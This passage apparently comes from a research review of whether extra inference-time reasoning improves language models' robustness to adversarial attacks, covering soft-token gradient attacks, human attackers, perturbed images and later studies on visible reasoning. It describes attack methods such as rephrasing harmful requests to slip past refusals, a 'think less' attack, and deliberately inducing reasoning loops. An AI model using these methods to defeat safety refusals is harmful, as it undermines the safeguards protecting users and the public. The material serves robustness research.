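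The same applies to their white-box attack, which uses gradient descent on "soft tokens", arbitrary vectors fed to the model in place of words. Each step runs through a sampled chain of reasoning, so it takes more compute when the chain is longer. More reasoning helped against this attack on nearly all tasks, but attackers who could use several soft tokens of any size quickly approached a success rate of 100%.

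An experiment with 40 human attackers comes closer to measuring real effort. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, with almost no change between the second and fourth. If the highest level uses more than about twice the compute of the lowest, the defender's compute grew faster than the number of attempts, which roughly doubled.

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images. One set of images had been perturbed within an L-infinity bound of 16/255 to fool Google's Bard model. Accuracy on these images rose with more reasoning, as it did on the unaltered originals. But nobody had optimised the perturbations against o1, and the experiment didn't vary the attacker's effort. It shows that more reasoning improves resistance to existing adversarial images, but it doesn't show how well o1 would resist PGD with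 access to the model's gradients.

The trend had several exceptions. When the model had to refuse harmful requests, extra reasoning gave little protection against an attacker who could rephrase them, because the rephrased request often no longer clearly broke the rules. A "think less" attack caused o1-mini to cut its reasoning short, which made it easier to fool. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops in these cases, and that an attacker could cause these loops on purpose.

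Later work found that the benefit depends on whether the attacker can see the model's reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, reproduced the improvement on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when they dropped the assumption that the reasoning stays hidden, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is a serious problem for using the method under the white-box threat model that most image defenses assume, because a white-box attacker can see the reasoning.

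*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested white-box attacks on models that take both images and text, and found that extra reasoning helped only if the model already had some robustness. An open model with 20 billion parameters gained little from extra reasoning at first. After the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images, the same increase in reasoning made the model significantly more robust.
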